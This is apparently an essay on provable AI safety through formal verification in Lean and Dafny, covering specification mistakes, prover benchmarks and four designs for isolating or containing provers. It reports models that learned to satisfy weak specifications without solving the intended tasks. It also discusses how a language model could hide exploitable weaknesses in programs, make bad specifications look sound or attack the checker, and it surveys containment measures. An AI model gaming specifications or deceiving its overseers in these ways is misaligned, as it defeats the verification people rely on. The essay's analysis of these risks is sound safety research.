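A sound checker can still accept a proof of something nobody meant to prove. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, proposes tests for Lean code that an AI has written. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the four questions:

- Does the formal statement match the informal claim?
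- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
- Does a second kernel agree?

The statement can be hard to get right. One of Buzzard's examples looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the prover succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

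Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader could easily assume so.

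Artificial Wasteland, a small website, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files prove. The sample is tiny, but it fits the impression that people misstate theorems far more often than kernels accept false ones.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that faithfully translating mathematical text into a formal language is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem does not follow the written proof it accompanies. Safety proofs avoid part of this difficulty because only the statement has to be translated faithfully. Any valid proof of a correctly formalized safety claim will do, whether or not it matches an argument in ordinary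 language. The worst-case result also does not prevent experts from checking a particular statement.

Isolation does not prevent a prover from exploiting a weak specification. For a thesis supervised by Tegmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write verified programs in Dafny. Their reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problems. For example, a sorting specification that only requires ordered output would accept a program that always returns an empty list. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a new round of training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

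A system's knowledge can matter more when it writes a program than when it writes only a proof. People run the program rather than just receiving a verdict, and the system decides everything the specification leaves open. A language model could use that freedom to hide a weakness for someone to exploit later, or to choose wording that influences users. An isolated system could also produce a bad program, but it could not target people in this way.

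### Proofs about programs

Most proposals for provable safety need theorems about software, and these theorems differ from competition problems. Tan points out that there is far less verified code to learn from than formal mathematics, and that someone has to devise the specification as well as the program. Published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for every line of code.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tests one system, EasyProver, on both kinds of problem. EasyProver runs Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without further training. The model can hand parts of a proof to copies of itself, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

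| Test | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | University competition mathematics | 669 of 672 (99.6%) |
| IMO 2026 | Olympiad mathematics | 6 of 6 |
| NTP4VC | Conditions from industrial program verification | 597 of 600 (99.5%) |
| VERINA | Small verified programs | 189 of 189 |
| AEGIS | New claims about translated Rust programs | 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%) |

The results for NTP4VC and VERINA include statements that EasyProver proved false. Progress on VERINA was fast. In May 2026, Tan's best system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks, and by October EasyProver had settled all 42.

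Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS because the older tests had become too easy. A language model writes a solution to a programming problem in Rust, a tool translates it into Lean, and another agent writes claims about the result. The proofs have to deal with details that mathematicians usually ignore. For example, the average of two numbers is (a + b)/2, but with 32-bit unsigned numbers the sum must not exceed 4,294,967,295. A proof has to show that the sum stays within range, that no step divides by zero, and that every loop preserves the facts used in later steps.

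The 52.7% was measured with a limit of 30 minutes per claim. The agent also writes some claims that it intends to be false, so part of the remainder may be impossible to prove. Even so, near-perfect scores on competition problems do not carry over to every kind of program. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 5.3% on Amazon's cryptographic code, without access to HOL Light, was an earlier sign of this.

No isolated prover with a trained network appears to have a published score on NTP4VC, VERINA or AEGIS. But symbolic solvers already do much of the routine work in program verification. Dafny passes simple logical steps to such a solver, which needs no knowledge of the world. A person or a language model has to supply the ideas for the rest, for example by stating what a loop leaves unchanged.

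Isolated provers might do better on programs than on competition problems, because checking for overflow is repetitive and software could generate any number of practice programs, as it already does with geometry figures. In AEGIS, however, language models write both the programs and the claims, so a prover trained on them would depend on those models' knowledge.

### Specifications and world models need knowledge

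Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into finding an algorithm, writing a specification, writing a program that meets it, and proving that it does. An isolated prover can do the proving and perhaps some of the programming. A specification has to express what people want, and an isolated prover has no way to learn that.

Even software can lack a precise description. Python, for example, has no exact written definition, so a prover working only from axioms could not have discovered how it behaves. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agents copied the main Python interpreter into Lean, function by function. They worked from the interpreter's source code and compared each copy with the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. They had completed 4,071 functions by November 2026, and the proofs led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash the interpreter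 or corrupt its memory.

The physical world is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They think engineers may be unable to write accurate world models by hand for systems that deal with users or the economy, and they suggest, among other options, having language models write them.

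Some safety proofs can avoid modeling human psychology. The world model can list all the actions a person might take, without assigning probabilities to them, and the proof then has to cover every one. A proof about a self-driving car, for example, could cover a pedestrian walking in any direction below a certain speed. An isolated prover could work with such a model. The method fails when safety depends on how people actually behave, as it does for chatbots, because no useful chatbot is harmless under every possible reaction to its advice.

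Errors in the world model also limit what a perfect proof is worth. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this guarantee falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. A better world model can raise that figure, but a stronger prover cannot.

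An isolated prover can also learn about people from formal specifications and world models. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, and that it would be hard to specify a transit system without modeling its passengers. The prover would learn very little about people from a theorem about a lock or a compiler, but a theorem about whether an AI system can deceive its users has to describe those users in some detail. The prover would therefore lose its isolation when working on some of the theorems that matter most.

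Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits applies most strongly to specifications. People have to read a specification to judge whether it expresses what they want, and no checker can do this for them. A language model that drafts the specification could make a bad one look reasonable. An isolated system could not do this, but it could not draft the specification either. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even a superhuman theorem prover would not obviously lead to a good future, because someone would still have to turn human goals into theorems.

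### Four designs compared

These risks apply differently to each way of building the system:

| Design | Capability lost | Risk removed | Main risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation (axioms and self-made problems) | Nearly everything outside geometry | Almost all knowledge of people | Simple checker faults and wrong specifications |
| Formal data only | About half of miniF2F and probably almost all of PutnamBench | Knowledge of people from ordinary text | The same, plus traces of people in the data |
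| Language model behind a checker | Almost none | Most false proofs | Deliberate attacks on the checker, and influence through other outputs |
| Isolated prover with lemmas from a language model | Unknown | Free-form output from the language model | Information in the lemmas |

Fully isolated provers are too weak to be useful for most safety proofs. Training on formal data makes a prover more capable and only slightly less isolated. Formal libraries contain comments and English names for theorems, but developers can delete the comments and replace the names with arbitrary labels. Translated problems are harder to clean because a language model determined how they are expressed.

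A language model behind a checker keeps nearly all of its ability, but it needs careful containment. Ganguly and colleagues freeze the theorem's statement so that the model can change only the proof. They also reject proofs that add axioms or contain Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Buzzard ran Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a restricted environment, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. For safety proofs, operators could also check each proof with several independent kernels and release only the verdict.

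Combining an isolated prover with a language model may be a good compromise, because the language model suggests lemmas for the prover to try, and a false lemma only wastes time. According to Kripner and Straka, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner raises BFS-Prover-V2 from 86.1% to 95.1% on miniF2F. But BFS-Prover-V2 is itself built on a language model. An isolated prover might gain more, because it generates fewer useful lemmas itself, or less, because it cannot prove the lemmas it receives.

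Lemmas also bring information back into the prover. With the HOList prover's vocabulary of 1,254 symbols, a lemma of 200 symbols can carry up to about 2,000 bits. Most possible strings make no sense as lemmas, so the actual amount is lower, but thousands of lemmas could still carry a lot of information. If the prover trains on them, the information stays in its weights. Operators can prevent this by restoring the original network after every theorem.

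Definitions need stricter control than lemmas. The prover has to prove a lemma before using it, but it cannot prove that a definition is appropriate. A language model that supplied definitions could change what the final theorem means. The model should therefore state the lemmas it suggests using only terms that people have already defined and checked.

Even with these precautions, the combined design is little safer than a well-contained language model alone. Restricting the language model to a fixed list of tactics also keeps free-form code away from the kernel, without requiring a second, weaker prover. An isolated prover makes more sense for a small set of critical theorems, such as those about the checker itself, when people suspect that the available language models would try to deceive them. People could write and check the lemmas for those theorems themselves.
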